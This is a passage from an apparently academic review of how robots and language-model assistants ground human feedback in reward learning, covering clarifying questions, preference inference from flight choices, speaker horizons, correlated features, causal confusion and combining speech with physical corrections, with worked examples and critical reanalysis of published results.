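BRIDGE, a system for robots that scratch, feed or wash a person, also uses context first to work out what feedback refers to. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4.1 the planned motion, labelled with the nearest body part at each point, along with the last exchange. If the robot is working on the left arm, "my elbow" means the left elbow. "A little bit more" after "go faster" means slightly faster still. When the context doesn't make the request clear, as with "This doesn't feel good", the robot leaves its motion unchanged and asks open questions until it does understand. The language model judges what counts as unclear, so BRIDGE lacks the statistical guarantee that KnowNo offers.

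### What to ask

The wording of the question affects how much the user has to do. A robot that points at one object after another and asks "do you mean this object?" would need an average of 1.7 questions with three equally likely candidates and 3.9 with seven. *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested a robot that describes its guess instead, as in "do you mean this red cup?" The user can reply "no, the red cup on the right", which may identify the object in one exchange. The robot's wording also influenced the answers. A few of the 16 participants said they wouldn't have used descriptions like "top left" if the robot hadn't done so first.

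In Terashima and colleagues' method, the robot chooses its question by information gain, the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce uncertainty. For example, if two of four cups are red, one is blue and one is white, and two are large and two are small, the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking about size always leaves two candidates, a gain of 1 bit. Asking about colour leaves two candidates half the time and one candidate the other half, a gain of 1.5 bits, so the robot asks about colour. If two properties tie, it asks about the one that people remember more easily. In a survey of 1,200 people, printed text and colour usually ranked near the top, and size ranked last in every category of object.

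The researchers tried this on photographs of everyday objects, with requests like "bring me a drink" and a single question each. All three methods below used Gemini 3 Pro.

| How the robot chose its question | Right object found | Mean rank for ease of answering (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| The model asked freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| The model picked one property | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, then ease of recall | 88.5% | 1.36 |

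Even the best questions left the robot with the wrong object in 11.5% of cases, although the researchers had excluded objects that the model failed to detect and chosen scenes that one good question could resolve. With this rate as the error after asking and GPT-5's 23.6% as the error when guessing, the inequality above implies that a question is worthwhile only if a wrong attachment is at least eight times as bad as having to ask. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different tasks, but a mistake that stays in the reward function could easily be that bad.

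### What asking costs the user

Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90. The robot paused for an average of 1.7 seconds after each utterance before it continued with the changed motion. It answered 17% of utterances with a question, in some cases probably because of speech recognition errors. Each question required at least one more reply from the user and another short wait. In interviews, the participants were uniformly positive about the questions but divided about the robot's spoken confirmations, which one of them expected to become "annoying" over time. Each person took part in only one session, so the study could not test whether the questions would also become annoying.

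Participants felt that BRIDGE understood them better than a version that never spoke, but they rated their success at the tasks about the same. The silent version ignored unclear utterances and carried on as before, so this comparison doesn't test whether asking is more accurate than guessing. The ratings of success are also unreliable. When the robot washed their arms, participants gave high ratings even to a version that never changed its motion, and some believed they had felt the change they had asked for. Users like these may not notice when a robot has attached a comment to the wrong thing, which is a good reason for the robot to ask what they meant.

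A more direct measurement of effort comes from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot from one demonstration to the next, since this suggests that the person wasn't attending to them. It then names the feature, as in "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. Twelve people guided a real robot arm under three conditions:

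| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload score | Seconds per demonstration | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 | 2 |
| Showed its current best route | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 | 5 |

The reward improved only when the robot named the feature. The differences in workload, time and preference were not statistically significant. With twelve participants, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it found no evidence that a specific question is more tiring than a vague one. The main burden is the demonstrations themselves, and three take about 50 seconds.

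The improvement is relevant to grounding because most of it came from the learner having a good idea of what the new demonstrations were about. After naming a feature, the robot treats the new demonstrations as mostly about that feature. When Merker and colleagues removed this assumption and treated all demonstrations alike, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017. People changed their movements somewhat, but this contributed less. The experiment also made the task easy for the robot, because the feature it named was always the right one.

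*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same team, replaces the demonstrations with quicker comparisons. The robot shows the user two routes that differ in the uncertain feature, asks them to focus on that feature, and has them pick a route. In simulations with few questions, directing the comparisons at the uncertain features improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method. In a user study, both the choice of comparisons and the request to focus improved the learned reward.

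An answer like "the first one" names no object, so it is as ambiguous as "stay away". The robot has asked the user to focus on the distance to the person, so it assumes that no other feature influenced the choice. But suppose the user picks the first route because it also passes farther from the laptop. The robot then credits the whole choice to the distance to the person, which is the kind of error its question was meant to prevent.

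## Feedback that names an action or option instead of a feature

A user who says "the first one", "go to the top left" or "I'd like the JetBlue flight" tells the learner what to do, but not why. The traveller may care about the airline, the price or the departure time, and may have said "JetBlue" only because it was the quickest way to identify the flight. The learner can therefore carry out the request correctly and still attach it to the wrong feature.

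In the 2021 game with coloured shapes, the rule for "you should have" comments credits every shape in the corner the teacher names. Suppose the top left holds three pink circles, a blue square and a yellow triangle, and the teacher wants only the circles. After "top left would have been better" (+17), the regression raises the weight for pink circles by 4.6, but also raises those for blue squares and yellow triangles by 1.5 each.

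The flight example works in a similar way. Suppose a traveller sees three flights and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" (the numbers are invented):

| | Airline | Price | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 | JetBlue | $150 | 9:00 |
| Flight 2 | Delta | $250 | 6:00 |
| Flight 3 | American | $350 | 12:00 |

Flight 1 is the only JetBlue flight and also the cheapest. We can compare possible reasons for choosing it by scoring each flight 1 or 0 for being JetBlue, from 0 ($350) to 1 ($150) for cheapness, and from 0 (6:00) to 1 (12:00) for lateness. All four sets of weights below make Flight 1 the best choice, but they don't all give the same best choice the next day, when the traveller can fly at 9:00 with JetBlue for $300 or with Delta for $150.

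| Reason for the choice | JetBlue | Cheapness | Lateness | Scores of flights 1, 2, 3 | Next day's booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0, 0 | JetBlue |
| Price | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2, 1, 0 | Delta |
| Both | +1 | +1 | 0 | 2, 0.5, 0 | JetBlue |
| Price, and a weaker wish to leave late | 0 | +2 | +1 | 2.5, 1, 1 | Delta |

The choice rules out some reasons. For example, a traveller who cared only about leaving late would have taken Flight 3. But the choice alone can't show whether the airline or the price mattered. Any further evidence has to come from the traveller's wording, which was "the JetBlue flight" and not "the cheapest flight".

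### The flight-booking study

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the wording helps. Online workers played in pairs, one as customer and one as assistant. Each customer received made-up preferences, with weights from −1 to 1 on eight features such as price, number of stops and arrival time. In the first round, the customer looked at three flights and typed a message about the best one. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either guess the customer's best flight (25 points if right, −100 if wrong) or give up 20 points for another message. This gave customers a reason to explain their preferences as well as identify a flight. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages, ranging from "jetblue one" to long lists of likes and dislikes.

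Earlier systems handled such messages in two steps. They mapped the message to an action, then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that would explain the action. This ignores everything in the wording except which flight it picks out. Lin and colleagues instead assumed that customers choose their words for two purposes, to get the right flight now and to reveal preferences that will help later:

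P(message | preferences) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the probability that someone with these preferences would use the message to point out the best flight on offer. P_reward is the probability that they would use it to describe their preferences, regardless of which flights are on offer. The number α measures how "nearsighted" the speaker is, and the researchers set it to 0.5. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the preferences from the message, as the pragmatic listener does for objects.

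To see how α affects the listener's belief, suppose the only possible reasons are the first two in the example, airline and price, and that they start out equally likely. Suppose also that a customer who is only pointing out Flight 1 is equally likely to call it "the JetBlue flight" or "the cheapest flight", while a customer describing a preference always names the feature that matters. The probability of hearing "JetBlue" is then 1 − α/2 if the reason is the airline and α/2 if it is the price. These add up to 1, so after hearing "JetBlue", the listener's probability that the reason is the airline is also 1 − α/2. That is 100% for α = 0, 75% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 1, where the wording reveals nothing beyond the choice of flight.

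Lin and colleagues tested their learners on the 91 highest-scoring games. After each round, they measured how often the learner used its estimated preferences to pick the customer's best flight from new sets of three. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| What the learner used | Correct on new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the message picked out (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the wording (α = 0) | 57.8% |
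| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Flight or wording, whichever did better in that round | 62.9% |

The older two-step approach, shown in the first row, did worst. Combining both sources beat using the wording alone by only 1.3 points. None of these learners came close to recovering the customers' reasons. A program given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the other five would have scored 60.2%. The learners are also dated, since they used BERT, a small language model from 2018. They identified the right flight in only about 74% of cases, and a learner that picks the wrong flight infers reasons for preferring the wrong option.

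The wording helped most in the early rounds, because people tend to mention the features they care about most. Later, people often repeated themselves, while each new choice of flight gave some information about all eight features. This may explain why the learner that used only the flight scored 37 points higher on "the cheaper the better" than the learner that used only the wording, even though the message sounds like a general statement about price.

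Repetition can also mislead the learner, because the model treats each message as independent evidence. With α = 0.5, each "JetBlue" in a situation like the example triples the odds that the airline is the reason. After three such messages the odds are 27 to 1, even if the customer habitually names flights by airline.

The last row of the table shows roughly how much the learner lost by using the same α for every message, although some of the 3.8-point gap comes from choosing α with hindsight. Lin and colleagues did not find a way to choose α in advance. They leave open whether someone who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" likes JetBlue in general or only wants a flight that those words happen to identify.

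### Instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

The mushroom study by Sumers and colleagues, also from 2022, offers an account of when people speak about the present choice and when they speak more generally. The participants, acting as guides, could give a tourist an instruction, which names an action ("take the spotted red mushroom"), or a description, which gives the value of a feature ("spotted is +1"). The best message depends on the horizon, H, the number of choices that the speaker expects the listener to make with its help. A guide who stays for the tourist's only choice has a horizon of 1. If the tourist will go on to three more patches alone, the horizon is 4. The speaker tries to maximise

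U = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

Present reward is what the listener will earn from the visible mushrooms after hearing the message. Future reward is what the listener will earn on average in patches that neither the speaker nor the listener has seen. The fraction 1/H plays much the same role as α in the flight study.

In the experiment, a mushroom's value was the sum of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1), and every patch held three of the nine kinds. Suppose the guide and the tourist are looking at three red mushrooms, one of each texture. If the tourist follows every message exactly and picks at random when it doesn't apply, the formula gives:

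| Message | Present reward | Future reward | U at H = 1 | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| "Green is +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

When the tourist visits only one patch (H = 1), the instruction is as good as any other message. When the tourist visits four (H = 4), the best message is about green, a colour that isn't in the patch. Participants roughly followed this pattern, favouring instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when there were more to come.

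### Assuming the wrong horizon

Suppose the guide, thinking only of this patch, says "take the spotted red one." A listener that assumes H = 1 compares the three mushrooms in view. All of them are red, so the value of red cancels out, and the listener learns only that spotted is better than solid or striped. A listener that assumes H = 4 expects the advice to work in later patches too, where some mushrooms will be green or blue. Recommending spotted red mushrooms for those patches makes sense only if they are better than most others, so the listener raises its estimate for red. But red is worth nothing, and the guide mentioned it only to identify the mushroom.

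The same mistake can lead a learner to infer a lasting preference for JetBlue from "I'd like the JetBlue flight." If the traveller is thinking almost entirely of today's booking (α = 0.9), the learner should be only 55% confident that the airline is the reason for the choice. A learner that assumes the traveller is giving general advice (α = 0.1) will be 95% confident.

To measure the effect of a wrong horizon, Sumers and colleagues looked at more than the average future reward. They had each listener learn by trial and error, starting from what it had inferred, and added up the reward it lost over the next 25 choices.

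| Listener | Average future reward | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Always assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Always assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers H from the message | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener that assumes too short a horizon is too cautious, because it treats general advice as a remark about one patch. In this experiment, that error was more harmful than assuming too long a horizon. But horizons of 1, 2 and 4 were about equally common, so assuming H = 4 was badly wrong for only a third of the messages. That assumption would probably work less well with people who mostly talk about the choice in front of them, as travellers booking a flight often do.

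The listener that inferred the horizon treated an instruction as evidence of a short horizon and a description as evidence of a long one. It outperformed the literal listener only on instructions, by 0.42 per message. On descriptions it did worse by 0.07, apparently because its model of the speaker predicted that guides would exaggerate when that would help the tourist, whereas the participants almost always told the truth.

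Unlike ordinary speech, the menus in this experiment kept instructions and descriptions separate. "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is phrased as an instruction but also names a feature, so its phrasing is a much weaker clue to the horizon.

Assistants that save preferences from old conversations face the same problem today. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a test of such memory systems from real chats. It first had to remove isolated requests and conversations that were mostly about translating or rewriting text, because these usually reflect temporary needs. Two experienced annotators checked a sample from the main screening step, which also applied other criteria, and agreed in only 81% of cases.

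In one of the remaining test cases, a user had asked for a short text about how much the musician Pat Metheny had meant to them. The test question then asked for a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. With four of the five memory systems, GPT-5.6 Luna named Metheny in all ten of its answers. The user clearly admires Metheny, but that is a weak reason to choose him for every diplomatic event.

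### Language models and the reason behind a choice

Newer studies have tested whether large language models can infer preferences from choices. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a model recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds. After each recommendation, a simulated customer names the right flight without giving a reason, as in "I prefer Flight 2". The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the customer is one of 624 possible customers. After the fifth round, eight models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly from new sets of flights 37% to 58% of the time, compared with 47% for people who played the assistant.

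Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models for the task. They used either the customers' true choices or the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma, trained on the true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
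| Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The last row is the most informative about grounding. The program starts by treating all 624 customers as equally likely, discards those who would have chosen differently, and averages the preferences of the rest. No assistant with that starting point could be expected to do better from the same choices, yet the program still picks the wrong flight 42% of the time after one choice and 19% of the time after five. The models in this study are old, and current ones may well come closer to the program's score, but even a better model can't infer a reason from choices that don't reveal it.

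A model can do better than this if it already knows what people tend to want. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest option. When 500 real people played the customer, these models did well after a single choice but did not improve after that, presumably because most people's preferences were easy to guess. With simulated customers, whose preferences were random, Gemma was less accurate the further those preferences were from its initial assumptions. Such a model would misread a traveller who pays extra to fly with JetBlue.

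A model can understand the reason for a customer's choice and still recommend the wrong option. Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the customer's preferences, for example for price on a scale of 1 to 5, and calculated the best flight from those ratings. For Gemma without extra training, this gave the right flight 48% of the time, compared with 37% when it chose directly. Telling it the Bayesian program's estimate of the customer's preferences hardly improved its direct choices.

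*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the same models' internal activations to look for the estimates. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program's guesses agreed with that program's recommendations in 84% of cases, and the one trained on true choices agreed in 69%. The second model's activations contained more information about the customer's preferences than its recommendations used. Accuracy on new flights can therefore understate how much a model has inferred about the customer's reasons.

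In both of these studies the customers identified flights only by number, so neither tested whether a model can tell if a word like "JetBlue" is a reason for the choice or just a label for the flight. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) includes conversations in which users accept or reject options in words. But *Towards Natural Personalization* points out that those users also state their preferences, which leaves little to infer. These tests don't show how often a current model mistakes a label for a reason.

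A better choice of options would help. When two flights differ only in price, the customer's choice gives direct evidence about their price preference, and Qiu and colleagues found that their trained models, unlike the original Gemma, learned more from such informative sets. An assistant can also consider several possible reasons for a choice. *From Weights to Words* (2026) does part of this by prompting a language model to list several general reasons for choosing each of two options. The assistant can also ask the customer, as in a version of the flight task from *Value of Information* (2026), where the model can ask one multiple-choice question about a single aspect of the customer's preferences. In the JetBlue example, asking "does the airline matter to you?" would be enough to distinguish between the first two reasons.

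## Features that change together in the observed behaviour

In the flight example, either the airline or the price could explain the choice because one flight had both advantages. Two features can also coincide for much longer, as with the laptop that has always stood on the small table. Such features are correlated, which means they rise and fall together in the behaviour the learner has seen, so the learner cannot tell them apart however often that behaviour is praised.

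The regression that Sumers and colleagues use shows why. Suppose the robot stays half a metre from the laptop and half a metre from the table, and the owner says "good job" with a sentiment of +17. Praise concerns the whole attempt, so f = (0.5, 0.5). As before, each weight starts with mean 0 and variance 25, and the noise has variance 0.5. The update is then:

- new weight for each feature = 25 × 0.5 × 17 / (12.5 + 0.5) = 16.3
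- new variance of each weight = 25 − 12.5² / 13 = 13.0
- new covariance of the two weights = 0 − 12.5² / 13 = −12.0

The negative covariance means that if the true value of one weight is above 16.3, the other is probably below it. The variance of their sum has dropped from 50 to 1.9, so the learner's estimate of the sum, about 33, is now fairly precise. The variance of their difference is 13.0 + 13.0 + 2 × 12.0 = 50, the same as before the owner spoke. Weights of 33 and 0, or 0 and 33, would explain the praise as well as an even split. Ten more compliments would further reduce the variance of the sum but leave the variance of the difference at 50.

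Suppose the owner adds "I don't mind how close you get to the table", and the learner scores this as a description of the table, f = (0, 1), with a sentiment of 0.

| | Laptop weight | Table weight | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| After "good job" | 16.3 | 16.3 | 50 |
| After the comment about the table | 30.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The laptop's weight almost doubles even though the comment doesn't mention the laptop. The sum of the two weights was already known, so any weight the table loses goes to the laptop. This makes a comment that separates two correlated features very informative, but also more harmful to misground. If the learner matched "table" to the laptop, the last row would be reversed, with 30.9 on the table, 0.6 on the laptop and the same small variance. If the features were uncorrelated, the same error would not have changed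 the table's weight.

### High test accuracy with the wrong feature

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. Programs trained on it can learn to run to the right rather than to get the coin. The reward in CoinRun is correct during training, but the confusion is harder to notice when the learner also has to infer the reward.

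Tien, He and colleagues studied that case with three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained a neural network on 52,326 pairs of trajectories, with the better one in each pair labelled, and it learned a reward that explained the labels. The labels came from a known true reward that stood in for a person's preferences, so there was no doubt about what those preferences were. They then trained a second program to behave in whatever way scored highest under the learned reward.

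| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. As it did, the distance between spoon and mouth shrank together with the signed difference in their positions, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The network based its reward on the signed difference, so the reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. The new pairs in the test came from the same kind of behaviour and contained the same correlation, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

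In the feeding task, the learned reward gave an average of 277 to the behaviour trained on it and 124 to the behaviour trained on the true reward. It ranked the worse behaviour higher, so the second program was not at fault.

Removing irrelevant features from the learner's list was an effective remedy in the reaching task, where the network had connected reward with the speed of the arm's joints and the robot had learned to fold its arm and spin. It did not help with feeding, because there the misleading quantity was part of a feature that mattered. Removing too much can also hurt performance. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

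Inaccurate labels also made the behaviour worse, often without lowering test accuracy. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that had seen less data.

None of these learners used language, and all of the labels were synthetic, but the same reasoning applies directly to comments. A coffee robot could predict every reaction its owner has had so far and still have put the reward weight on the wrong feature, the table.

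### One push, several features

Physical corrections have the same problem more severely, because people can rarely change one feature on its own. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also leaves the centre of the lane, and may end up closer to a puddle. The simplest learning rule adds the change in each feature to that feature's weight, so it treats the correction as evidence that the driver wants to be far from cones, away from the centre of the lane and close to puddles.

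*Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, by Andrea Bajcsy, Anca Dragan and two other researchers, addresses corrections that change several features at once. Its abstract, reprinted in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, says that real users' corrections don't isolate the problem. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) describes the resulting method, which assumes that the person means to change exactly one feature at any moment. The robot works out which feature that most likely is, treats changes in the others as accidental, and updates only that feature's weight. The person can correct a different feature a moment later.

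This rule removes the over-inclusion, since the lane and the puddle no longer get undeserved weights, but it risks substitution. If the robot infers that the driver was steering towards the puddle, it attributes the whole correction to the puddle and none of it to the cone. The rule also provides no way to conclude that none of the robot's features fits. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) makes this criticism of learning from corrections more generally, arguing that even methods that track their uncertainty estimate which of their hypotheses is right, but not whether any of them is.

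### Adding words to a steering correction

A driver who says "steer clear of the cone" while turning the wheel indicates which feature the correction is about, which the one-feature rule has to guess. QuickLAP, the driving system by Abi Nader and colleagues whose update formula appeared earlier, builds on this idea. It uses GPT-4o to turn the driver's words into a feature mask, a proposed change in each weight and a confidence in each proposal.

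The formula combines three pieces of evidence about the change in a weight, δ. The steering correction pushes δ in the direction in which the feature changed. The prior pulls δ back towards zero with a strength p, which is small for features in the mask and huge for the rest. The language model's proposal pulls δ towards the proposed change, with a strength of 1/v. The most probable δ is the value at which these balance:

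steering change − p × δ − (δ − proposed change) / v = 0

Solving for δ gives the earlier formula. The uncertainty v is roughly ((1 − confidence) / confidence)², which is about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.9 and 16 at 0.2.

In an invented example of correlated features, the driver's swerve raises the cone feature by 0.6 and lowers lane position by 0.3 and distance to the puddle by 0.2. For "steer clear of the cone", the language model marks only the cone and proposes +3 with a confidence of 0.9. For "be careful", it marks the cone and the puddle and proposes +1 and +0.5 respectively, with a confidence of 0.2.

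| Evidence used | Cone weight | Lane weight | Puddle weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Steering, restricted to the cone by the mask | +0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Full method, "steer clear of the cone" | +2.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Full method, "be careful" | +0.62 | 0 | −0.16 |

In the last row, the language model correctly proposed that the driver wants more distance from puddles, but the weight still moved the wrong way. When confidence is low, the update depends on the steering, including its side effects. The mask protects only the features it leaves out, so a vague comment that produces a broad mask brings back much of the original problem.

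### Errors in simulation

Abi Nader and colleagues ran 600 driving simulations. At set moments, up to four times per run, a simulated driver with known weights corrected the steering and said one of six utterances, all meant to be about the cone. The researchers then scaled the learned and true weights to the same length and took the mean squared difference, so 0 is a perfect score.

The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, shows the result of applying the paper's formula to a learner that puts all its weight on the cone. A learner that started from scratch and grounded every utterance perfectly would end up with this weighting.

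| Scenario | Steering alone | Steering and mask | Full method | All weight on the cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Four lanes, cones, puddles and cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Language clearly helped, but the paper's headline error reduction of over 70% doesn't hold everywhere. The full method reaches it only in the two-lane scenarios when compared with steering alone, and only in the scenario with a cone and a puddle when compared with steering and mask. Averaged over all four scenarios, the reduction compared with steering alone is 59%, and in the three-lane scenario it is 23%. The best score, 0.08, has a larger reported error margin of 0.11.

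The comparison with the last column suggests that something besides the cone weight often went wrong. The cause could be an overly broad mask, the learner's starting weights or side effects of the steering, but the published scores don't separate these. In the last two scenarios, the score also penalises the learner for not knowing something it was never told. The simulated driver cared most about distance to other cars, with a weight of 50 against 40 for cones, but never mentioned cars.

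The scores by utterance, averaged over the scenarios, say more about grounding. Steering alone scores about 0.51 throughout.

| Utterance | Steering and mask | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| "Be careful" | 0.387 | 0.277 |
| "Stay away from construction zones" | 0.369 | 0.209 |
| "Stay away from that thing" | 0.369 | 0.207 |
| "Watch out for that thing" | 0.369 | 0.206 |
| "Avoid the obstacle" | 0.369 | 0.188 |
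| "Steer clear of the cone" | 0.369 | 0.167 |

The full method does best when the driver names the cone and worst when the driver names nothing. With the mask alone (the middle column), five of the six utterances have the same error to four decimal places. The likely explanation is that GPT-4o produced the same masks for "that thing" as for "the cone", and that the wording mainly affected the size of the proposed change and the confidence. The mask accounts for less than half of the improvement. It reduces the average error from 0.51 to 0.37, and the proposed changes reduce it to 0.21.

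GPT-4o could interpret "that thing" because the prompt included how the steering had changed each feature. When the researchers gave it only the words, without the steering changes or the current weights, the error rose considerably and the model could no longer work out what vague commands like "stay away" referred to. The words and the steering each resolve an ambiguity in the other, much as the demonstrations did for incomplete commands in Hwang and colleagues' mug task. The same limit also applies here. If the swerve takes the car farther from both the cone and a parked car, the steering changes don't show which of them "that thing" is.

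### Why language alone did as well in simulation

Abi Nader and colleagues also tested a version that leaves the steering correction out of the formula and relies on the language model's proposals. In the four-lane scenario, this version scored 0.202 and the full method scored 0.206. In a second simulation, in which a robot arm had to carry a block around an obstacle, the scores were 0.043 for this version, 0.044 for the full method and 0.102 for physical corrections alone.

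The language model in this version still saw how the steering had changed each feature. The physical corrections therefore influenced its proposal, and the result does not show that they were unnecessary. The two versions are also almost the same calculation when confidence is high. At a confidence of 0.9, the full formula multiplies the steering change by only 0.012. The simulated utterances suited the method too, since each was about a feature on the learner's list. Because the words were clear and the language model already had the steering information, the steering term had little left to correct.

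Two studies tested whether this holds with people. In the first, 12 expert users corrected a simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse while explaining each correction aloud. Much as in the simulations, both versions with language did better than physical corrections alone, and the two had similar errors.

In the second study, 15 people without that expertise, many with a technical background, used a steering wheel and a microphone. The researchers first showed them the driving style to teach, which provided known true weights for comparison. Each participant tried three methods.

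| Method | Error | Understandable (1 to 7) | Average rank (3 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.58 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Language alone | 0.57 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Full method | 0.46 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Here the full method had a significantly lower error than language alone (p = 0.015) and steering alone (p = 0.040). The researchers attribute this to drivers often speaking indirectly, in ways that didn't correspond to any feature on the list. This made the language model's proposals less reliable, but the full method could still use the steering correction, which the language-only version lacked.

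If the researchers used the same formula as in simulation, as they describe it, weights unrelated to the true ones would score 0.33 to 0.40 in these scenarios, and the best method did worse than that. Participants also rated that method below the middle of the scale for how well it understood them. With 15 people, and a different scenario for each method a person tried, the study supports the ranking of the methods much better than it supports any claim that the car had learned what the drivers wanted.

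One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. Steering alone would have lowered the weight on distance to the obstacle. According to the researchers, the full method avoided this by weighing the two signals by confidence. The formula shows when that works. Suppose the steering reduces the distance feature by 0.4 and the language model proposes +2, the most that the cap allows. The weight then changes as follows:

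| Confidence | Change in weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.97 |
| 0.5 | +0.80 |
| 0.2 | −0.26 |

The learner follows the driver's words when the confidence score is above about 0.31. Below that, it follows the driver's hands and learns the opposite of what the driver said. The researchers give "Stay away" as an example of an ambiguous utterance that should receive only moderate confidence, so its score may have been close to the threshold. The method assumes that the confidence scores are accurate, and the researchers have not tested how well it works when they aren't. Nor have they measured its behaviour on contradictory inputs beyond this anecdote.

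### Asking which features mattered

QuickLAP uses whatever the driver happens to say. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead ask for the missing information. Their learner shows a person two options and asks which is better, as in ordinary preference learning, then asks which is better on each feature and which features mattered for the choice.

The last question does the most for correlated features. Peng and colleagues assume that features the person doesn't mention were irrelevant to the choice, so exchanging their values between the two options should leave the preference unchanged. This creates comparisons that nobody ever saw. Suppose the owner prefers route A to route B and says that the laptop was the reason:

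| | Laptop distance | Table distance |
|---|---|---|
| Route A (preferred) | 0.6 m | 0.6 m |
| Route B | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Invented route A′ (assumed preferred) | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| Invented route B′ | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |

The original choice implies only that the two weights have a positive sum. The invented choice implies that the laptop's weight is larger than the table's, which no comparison of real routes could have shown while the laptop stood on the table. If there are six features and the person names one, exchanging different combinations of the other five can produce 31 extra comparisons from a single answer.

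The learner must first ground the answer correctly. If it takes "laptop" to mean the table, all the invented comparisons teach it the wrong thing, and they outnumber the real one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume correct grounding. People may also leave out a feature because it seems too obvious to mention. To limit the damage, the method exchanges only values that occurred in the two options being compared, and doesn't treat the unmentioned features as irrelevant everywhere.

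In simulations where a person judges mushrooms by up to six features, the combined method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than any of the alternatives. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which is when an ordinary comparison includes the most irrelevant differences. The method also beat plain comparisons on 20 sets of flight preferences from Lin and colleagues' study, using feature masks that GPT-4 produced from the customers' real messages. It did so even though some messages were roughly worded, such as "american or delta prefered. more stops good, but long length of stops bad".

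Thirty-six people, in three groups of 12, then answered 30 mushroom questions each, and the combined method again learned best. As in the driving study, the researchers told the participants which preferences to use, so the participants knew exactly which features mattered. Someone with a vague dislike of a route may find the question much harder to answer.

People who only compared the options overall and feature by feature found it harder to describe their preferences than people who just picked the better option (p = 0.02), and they took longer (p = 0.03). People who also described what mattered showed neither difference, so, oddly, an extra task apparently made the work easier. Peng and colleagues suggest that describing the important features is more natural than rating every feature, but this group did both. With 12 different people in each group, chance is at least as good an explanation,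 and these results don't rule out that the extra questions are tiring.

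## Users' words that do not match the learner's features

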